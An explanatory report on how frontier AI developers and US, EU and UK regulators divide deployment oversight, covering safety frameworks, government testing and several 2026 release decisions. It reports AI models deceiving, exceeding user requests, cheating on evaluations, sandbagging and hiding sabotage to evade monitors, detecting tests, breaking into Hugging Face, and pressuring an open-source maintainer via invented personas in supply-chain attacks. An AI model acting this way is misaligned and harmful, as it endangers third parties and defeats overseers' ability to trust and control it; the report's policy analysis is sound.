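# How AI developers and regulators share the oversight of frontier model deployment

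## Who oversees the deployment of a frontier AI model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models, and each mostly decides for itself when to deploy them and with what safeguards. Since 2023, governments in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have taken on some of the oversight. They test some models before release, require companies to publish or hand over information, and in some places can punish companies that break the rules. None of the three requires developers to get official approval before releasing a frontier model.

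Policy writers use "frontier" in two senses. Toner and Fist, two researchers who summarised a series of workshops on the subject in 2023, distinguished models at the cutting edge of AI capability from models above a set level of risk. A model leaves the first category when better ones arrive but stays in the second permanently. They thought the cutting edge was the more workable basis for regulation, and computing power a useful but imperfect way to identify it. Regulators can measure how much computation went into training, but a legal threshold gives developers a reason to manipulate the count, much as bank customers in the United States split up transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. The federal government has since chosen a measure of capability. A June 2026 White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, defines a "covered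 frontier model" as one above a threshold of cyber capability, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets using a classified testing process.

### The stages of deployment

Deployment, or putting a model to use, usually happens in stages. The company's staff use the model first, for instance to write code. The company may then open it to trusted partners, such as organisations that defend computer networks or run critical infrastructure. General release makes the model available to the public or to any paying customer. These stages overlap. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that companies use models internally and test them with paid workers well before general release, so a model can have large effects before the public sees it.

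The distinction matters in law because authorities impose duties at different stages. In California, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new model available to a third party. The developer's own published framework covers the risks of internal use. Under the voluntary federal scheme, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. By then, the company may have been using the model internally for some time.

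A developer can release a model to the public by keeping it on its own servers, where it can watch how people use it and cut off access, or by publishing the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Once the weights are public, the developer loses both abilities, since anyone can copy the file. Even limited sharing can end this way. Anderljung and colleagues cited Meta's LLaMA, whose weights Meta offered only to approved researchers in February 2023; within a week users had posted them on several websites. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. If the newer finding holds, a developer that withholds a dangerous cyber capability gives everyone else some months to prepare.

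### Developers, regulators and testers

The developer is the company that trains a frontier model and controls access to it. A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information from developers, set rules or impose penalties. The clearest example is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It can request documents, evaluate models and demand corrective measures. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

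A government testing institute evaluates models but has no power of its own to block a release or punish anyone. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) observed in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill, but they also credited its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

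The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its name changed in October 2026, after President Trump ordered a replacement for the term "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the new term as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence". According to NIST's page for the renamed body, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks and helps industry write voluntary standards. Its job also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which would be unusual for a regulator.

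CAISI is one of several federal bodies involved. The June order assigns work to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. In October, the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Involving more offices may not lead to more regulation, since the vice president said the administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

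### Who decides what

Suppose a developer has trained a model that may be able to break into well-defended computer networks. Somebody has to decide how much of that ability is too much and which safeguards would make it acceptable. Somebody has to test the model. Judging the evidence is a separate job, since a test that finds nothing may only have been weak. Somebody then has to decide whether to permit release. After release, somebody has to watch for misuse and for abilities the tests missed. If harm occurs, somebody has to respond by tightening the safeguards, withdrawing the model, compensating victims or penalising the company.

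| Decision | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Developer; California makes large developers publish their frameworks | AI Act sets duties; developer works out the detail | Developer |
| Testing | Developer; CAISI and other agencies by agreement | Developer; AI Office can run its own evaluations | Developer; AISI by agreement |
| Judging the evidence | Developer | Developer; AI Office can overrule it | Developer; AISI can advise |
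| Permitting release | Developer | Developer; AI Office can demand restrictions afterwards | Developer |
| Monitoring use | Developer; serious incidents go to California's emergency office | Developer; serious incidents go to the AI Office | Developer; no general duty to report |
| Responding to harm | Developer; states and courts | Developer; AI Office and courts | Developer; courts and existing sector regulators |

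*Who holds each decision, December 2026.*

In the US, a clause in the June order provides that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. One of the ten gaps it lists is the lack of any power to restrict or halt a deployment.

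That absence followed from the government's policy that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. A minister stated this policy in July 2025, when a member of Parliament asked whether AISI would get statutory powers (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A medical regulator, for example, would oversee AI in medicine. Anderljung and colleagues had already given the main reason to doubt that this is enough for frontier models. A general-purpose model reaches users whom nobody can list in advance, including criminals and hostile governments that no sector regulator supervises. The Commons committee has moved in the same direction and thinks a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm may be necessary.

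### Why neither side can do the work alone

The developer knows how it trained the model, holds the records of its own tests and can run more at any time. It also controls which version of the model testers see. This matters because a model with its safeguards on may refuse a dangerous request that it could carry out. NIST (2026) reported that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards for this reason, and that CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings. Without the developer's help, a government would have to test the public version after release.

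Governments bring some knowledge of their own. Toner and Fist named cybersecurity and nuclear technology as fields where officials have particular expertise, and saw public testers as a remedy for developers "grading their own homework". A company earns money from a release, while much of the damage from a bad one would fall on people who never dealt with the company. Only a government can compel a company to disclose something or to stop, and governments answer to the people who would bear the harm. The Commons committee held that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with a government accountable to Parliament.

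A government with full legal powers could still oversee deployment badly. Anderljung and colleagues warned that if a regulator has too little expertise, the companies' far greater knowledge can lead to regulatory capture, in which the regulator favours the interests of those it regulates. They suggested hiring technical staff, seeking independent advice and imposing waiting periods before officials can take jobs in the industry. But expertise does not settle whose interpretation prevails when official testers and the company disagree about the same evidence. In Britain the company's does, and the Commons committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action in such cases.

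### The three building blocks of 2023

The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues is the usual starting point for dividing the work; Toner and Fist called it at the time the main existing paper proposing frontier regulation. It began from three difficulties. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, sometimes after release, when users find new ways to prompt a model or connect it to tools. Determined people can get round the safeguards on a deployed model. And capabilities spread, through theft, imitation or open publication. Rules that apply only where somebody uses AI in a hospital or a power station would come too late for all of these, so the paper argued for oversight from development onwards, and proposed three building blocks:

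- Standards: experts from companies, universities and civil society would work out safety practices, which governments could later make binding.
- Visibility: developers would register and report on their models, with audits and protection for whistleblowers as further sources of information.
- Compliance: governments would make sure that developers followed the standards, by means that could grow stricter with the risk.

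Most of the argument was about the compliance block. The mildest option was voluntary certification, which the paper described as insufficient without government backing. A supervisory authority could go further and name offenders, fine them or bar them from the market. The strictest option was a licence to deploy a model, comparable to the approval a drug needs before sale. The paper also considered licences for development, because a model can be stolen before release, and cited precedents in experimental aircraft and dangerous pathogens. It did not recommend licensing the models of 2023, on the grounds that this could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

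Toner and Fist proposed starting with a registry in which developers reported the computing power, test results and security practices of their largest models. They thought it was too early to require tests while nobody agreed on which tests to run. Regulation has since developed roughly as they proposed. California now requires developers to publish reports on new models and, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that developers may redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Standards are less settled, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about how to measure what AI adds to a user's abilities. Binding compliance exists mainly in the EU.

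The white paper relied on argument and analogies with other industries because there was no frontier AI regulator to study. Some of its authors worked for the companies concerned. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager acknowledged in *Frontier AI Regulation*, their short summary of the paper, that staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had taken part, and they called readers' suspicion of bias "healthy".

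### The voluntary commitments

Companies made promises before legislatures passed laws. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave the White House voluntary commitments that covered internal and external testing before release. In November the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park, and Britain and the United States both founded their testing institutes. Members of Parliament later said the summit had produced an agreement that developers would submit new models to AISI, the British institute. The agreement carried no penalty. Politico reported in April 2024 that many companies had still not shared their most advanced models before release, and a Meta executive said that companies were waiting for the two institutes to settle common procedures. In May a Commons committee urged the next government to publicly name any developer that withheld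 its models, in a statement carried by Wired-Gov. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are written policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. These promises were much more specific than the earlier ones, but each company still largely chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had met them.

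### Autonomy and cohesion

Developer autonomy is the developer's freedom to choose its own safeguards, tests and release dates. Regulatory cohesion is the degree to which different authorities make compatible rules and apply them consistently. The two conflict. If every developer decides what counts as an adequate test, two companies can release equally dangerous models with very different safeguards, and an authority has no common standard to hold them to. Imposing a common standard takes the decision away from the people who know the model best, and may write into law a test that is useless for the next model. Anderljung and colleagues, who favoured regulation, counted locking in rules this way among the risks of acting too early.

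The severity of the conflict depends on what authorities want to make uniform. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that California requires developers to put their reports on a public website, whereas the AI Act requires disclosure to regulators. A developer active in both California and the EU has to prepare two sets of documents, largely about the same tests, and would probably welcome a single form. But a single pass mark for those tests, or a waiting period before every release, would take away the freedom the developer has so far kept in all three jurisdictions.

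## How do developers decide whether to release a model?

The leading developers decide under their own safety frameworks. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. All three follow roughly the same steps. The company defines a dangerous level of capability, tests whether a new model has reached it and, if so, adds safeguards. Senior people then approve or refuse the release, and at launch the company publishes a system card, which is a report on its tests.

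### From threshold to system card

A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do that would call for stronger protection. OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve frameworks by the independent AI evaluator METR, quotes OpenAI's requirement that a High model have safeguards before deployment and that a Critical one also have them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

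The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. The first covers AI that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers AI that could replace the rare experts needed to invent new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage important work. The fourth covers AI that automates research, and Anthropic would consider it met if, for instance, AI progress doubled in speed and automated research was a plausible cause. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, for machine-learning research and for models that act against their developers' intentions. In April 2026 it added lower levels that trigger assessments earlier, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update.

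Testing starts with automated evaluations, which are easy to repeat. OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, that a low score can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. Experts then try to draw out the dangerous ability by hand, and the company makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

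In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automating AI research. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that this was becoming harder to establish and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The log also includes a 2024 review in which the company found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. These omissions can make a model look safer than it is, although Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

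Once a model crosses a threshold, the company has to show that its safeguards are adequate. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. It also vets users who need exemptions, pays outsiders to find weaknesses and guards the model's weights against theft. Earlier versions of its policy listed the controls required at each "AI Safety Level". Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models and now describes the argument a developer should be able to make about the remaining risk. This is close to a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a given deployment is acceptably safe. The new approach can adapt to unfamiliar models, but Anthropic acknowledged that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

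Outsiders learn most of what they know about a release from its system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company used the model internally, how often the model resisted attempts to get round its training, and where it had become harder to monitor. Six days after launch, OpenAI added a warning to the card that an absence of failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable. Two weeks after that, it corrected some health-related scores because it had set up the test wrongly. OpenAI deserves credit for these corrections, but the model was already in use when it made them.

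Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. It can redact sensitive material but must disclose that it has done so. The policy requires an outside review only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the redactions would keep readers from judging the conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the company's board, can ask for a review at other times.

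### Who can stop a release

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision and inform the board and the trust afterwards. But if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the danger from other companies' models, the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

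Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. At Google, a designated internal body must approve a safety case before broad deployment, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms and policies. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that its process includes explicitly deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

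The companies can also change their frameworks. Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to its governance framework, which the company wrote to meet its obligations in California and the EU. Material changes go to a board committee for oversight, and OpenAI publishes its reasons for them within 30 days. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025 and version 3.1 in April 2026.

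A developer can change its release commitments by revising its policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed in its first policy, in 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. A rewrite in February 2026 replaced that commitment with narrower ones. Anthropic will now delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if every relevant competitor has strong safety measures and it needs to catch up with them. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In April it clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought fit, but outsiders cannot hold it to an optional pause as they could to the original commitment.

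### How outsiders grade the frameworks

In December 2025, METR compared twelve frameworks and found that nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, examined how substantial such commitments are. The team, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It published a score, supporting quotations and its reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

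Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The team also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
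| Analysis: setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |

*Scores by area, from Stelling and colleagues.*

Much of the problem was vague wording. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". None scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. The vagueness matters legally because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A commitment only to consider a step is hard to violate, and Stelling and colleagues noted that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

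The benchmark is demanding because it comes from industries with decades of practice. Siméon Campos, the lead author of the proposal behind it, was also one of the graders. The team acknowledged that scoring involves judgement and that a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. The peer ceiling is harder to dismiss, because a company could score three times the median by copying commitments its competitors have already made, whatever one thinks of comparing AI with nuclear power.

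These grades all apply to older texts. Anthropic has since replaced the version that ranked first, Google has updated its framework, and OpenAI has added its governance document. Anthropic's new policy would probably gain marks for its provisions on outside review and lose some for dropping the promise to pause.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Two months later Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* The review found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much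 better the model was at finding them in practice. Britain's AISI also tested the model, which was the first to beat the institute's small, weakly defended practice network.

Anthropic's framework does not seem to have required the restriction. None of the four thresholds in the July text concerns hacking, and the changelog does not show that one was removed after the February rewrite. Because the restriction apparently went further than the company's written rules, those rules set no condition for ending it. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

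### GPT-6 Astra, August and September

OpenAI had a written threshold for hacking capabilities, called Critical. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Another reason for the delay was that OpenAI had already stopped some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the platform Hugging Face in July, though Astra was not involved in the break-in.

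On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and published much of its evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Since the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

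The company also had to show that its safeguards were good enough. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave the models very hard or impossible tasks, with decoys in the surrounding systems, to see whether they would break in to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the standard in its framework.

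OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. A limited set of organisations received it first, and paying users were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got access to its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published the same day, that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage.

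OpenAI had promised in August to work with government agencies on testing Astra. Its two September posts don't report what those agencies found or suggest that their approval was necessary. On 28 September AISI reported that the released model had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. Both assessments could be right, since the tests differed and Astra often seemed to detect that it was in AISI's simulation. But if a model can detect a test, its clean record with OpenAI's decoys is also weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

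### GPT-6.1 Astra, late September

On the day of AISI's report, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the industry had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human assistance. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model also went beyond what its users had asked for without checking back with them.

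In August the problem had been the model's ability, but this time it was the model's conduct. Outsiders also had much less information. OpenAI publishes system cards when it launches models, so a cancelled model need not have one, and the public explanation came mainly from press reports and Jain's statement. None of the reports mentions a government role, and Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, described the decision as seemingly unilateral. OpenAI said it would keep the same underlying model for later versions while it worked on the failings. By early December it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

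### Anthropic's pause, November

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

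Earlier that month, Anthropic had told investors in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated research because of what it expected from future models. Under the July policy, meeting this threshold requires closer monitoring and more security research, among other measures, but does not by itself require the company to stop training. As with Mythos, Anthropic seems to have done more than its policy required. The reasons Amodei gave did not involve the government.

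The training delay may have only a small effect. In a response published in December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and other companies have not stopped.

### Is this self-restraint?

OpenAI made a sacrifice when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra just before its annual developer conference, and some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson, who opposes leaving such decisions to companies, still thought OpenAI deserved a fair bit of credit. OpenAI also did not adjust its threshold to suit Astra, since the definition of Critical it applied in August was already in its governance framework in May. The rating brought extra work and publicity that a company in a hurry would have preferred to avoid.

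A threshold only determines when a model needs stronger safeguards, though. Someone still has to judge whether those safeguards are strong enough, and OpenAI had no comparable rule for that judgment. Its posts do not explain what refusal rate would have been too low, or why 91.5% was enough once the other layers of protection were in place. Another company could have looked at the same figures and delayed the release. The public does not have these figures for GPT-6.1 Astra, so it cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether an earlier model would have passed.

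The four publicised cases also cannot show how often developers make the right choice. People hear about restraint when a company announces it or a newspaper finds out, but a release that should have been held back looks like any other launch until something goes wrong. The cases are still evidence that two developers were willing to accept delays of some weeks, and in one case the loss of a model, without a legal order.

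It is unclear whether developers would accept a lasting disadvantage. Jackson argued that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which trail the leaders, have strong incentives to ignore safety concerns and catch up. Jackson wanted governments to assess models and decide which are safe to release. Anthropic described much the same pressure when it withdrew its promise to pause. As a remedy, its policy proposes that outside bodies decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

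## What can government testers do before a release?

CAISI and AISI can examine a model before its release if the developer lets them. They can then tell the developer, other officials and sometimes the public what they found, but they cannot order a delay. Since 2024 almost all leading American developers have agreed to some version of this arrangement, though their reasons and the outcomes of the tests differ.

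### How the testing agreements came about

Britain's AI Security Institute had begun testing models before deployment by February 2024, according to its publications index, *Updates on AISI's work*. That April, it agreed with its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models. In August, the US institute announced its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Before the end of the year, the two institutes had published joint pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

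MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change from a policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. The change was smaller for CAISI, which already had agreements with two of the leading developers.

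AISI expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025. On the day CAISI signed with Microsoft, AISI announced its own collaboration with the company on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

On 23 June Reuters relayed a New York Times report that the administration had been emailing Meta to press it to submit its models for voluntary review. Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement, and it had launched its Muse Spark model in April. A spokesperson said that Meta expected to sign soon, according to The Next Web (2026). In early August Meta attended a White House meeting on a new federal framework for testing. The companies present agreed to the arrangement, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The pressure may have worked, but Meta had been able to release a new model without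 an agreement about 20 months after OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs.

### What access the testers get

CAISI's May agreements cover evaluation before public release and further assessment afterwards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The agreements also let developers hand over model versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

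AISI also tests safeguards and how models behave. In November 2025 it published alignment tests that included a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. In July 2026 it described early lessons from attacking the monitors that developers use to watch their own models internally. A government could not easily do this work from outside, because the monitors are not public.

Government testers can have only a few days with a model before its release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November 2026, before its launch, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Four days would have been enough to test a chatbot with a list of questions, but models now work on a single task for many hours. AISI has found that its results depend on how much computing power it lets models use, so a tester who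 has to stop early may underestimate a model. It also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to check how a model got its score before relying on it.

The developer and the testers see the most of the test findings. AISI publishes some of its findings, often after the model has gone on sale. In the United States more of the process is secret, partly because CAISI can test in classified settings and partly because an executive order moved the most sensitive cyber assessments to the NSA.

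### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409 gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a test of cyber capability and a voluntary framework for sharing models. The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge. It does not name CAISI, and the head of CAISI's parent body, NIST, has only a consulting role.

The process begins with the classified benchmark. The director of the NSA sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security, insider risk and intellectual property. The developer and the government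 can also choose together which trusted partners get the model early, to help protect critical infrastructure.

A draft that leaked in May, which the president shelved, allowed a longer period of up to 90 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The signed version also added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies must consult. Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the two texts are otherwise nearly identical.

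The 30 days fall before the developer releases a model to trusted partners, as The Next Web reported. Under the order, developers give the government access before they plan to release a model "to other trusted partners", and the word "other" treats the government as a trusted partner too. Two other news reports described the timing differently. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) placed the 30 days before a model's broader release, and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, placed them before public release.

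How much the choice between the two readings matters depends on the release. OpenAI planned to offer GPT-6 Astra to paying users within days of the first organisations receiving it, so the two readings would give nearly the same dates. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview with selected partners for about two months before releasing a model of the same class to the public. Under the order, the government's period with such a model would end before those two months began. The order also sets no minimum, so a developer that offered a single day would still comply.

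The clause against licensing responded to a real possibility. Before the May draft, some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves drugs, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Both the draft and the signed order rule out licensing, but the clause limits only what the order's section on frontier models can authorise. Another section preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws.

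In June, Forlini reported, the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by subjecting them to export controls. It then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models became available again. This is the clearest case of the federal government changing the availability of a frontier model, and it relied on trade law.

### The August framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the agencies had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, staff from these and other companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, reviewed the framework at the White House. The administration does not plan to publish it. The order does not classify the framework, but the official told Axios that this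 did not mean the government would "broadcast" it.

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people briefed at the meetings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies review the models, which stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. The government encouraged companies to submit versions close to release. Testing a nearly finished model reveals more about the product people will use, but leaves the developer less time to fix any problems the testers find.

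Under one reported term, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff, which would limit internal deployment while the government runs its tests. It could also mean government employees, since the order calls for protection against insider risk when officials get access. Only the unpublished text could settle which employees are meant.

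The exclusion of open models is new, since the order defines a covered model by its cyber capability and makes no exception for published weights. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a lobbyist said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. CAISI and AISI can test a model without the developer's permission once its weights are public, but by then the model can't be withdrawn. In July they jointly reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. Some American companies with open models told Nolan they worry that customers might come to prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

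Critics from different camps objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who thinks the administration is regulating too much, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Keeping the benchmark itself secret makes sense, because developers could train their models to pass a published test and attackers could learn from it. Those reasons apply less clearly to how officials choose trusted partners, or what happens when they disagree with a developer. The reports also left open whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner, a practical question for AISI after a US request to delay British access.

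### GPT-6 Astra in simulations

AISI's finding about GPT-6 Astra followed an accident in its own testing. In late July the institute ran a routine cyber evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had given the models internet access and turned off important cyber safeguards. The agents then acted against real people and organisations. Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that, among other things, they tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. It said these came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents.

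In September, AISI tested for the same kind of conduct in simulations, where a model could misbehave without harming anyone. It looked for unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, in which a model tries, without authorisation, to reach a target through software the target relies on. GPT-6 Astra attempted these attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

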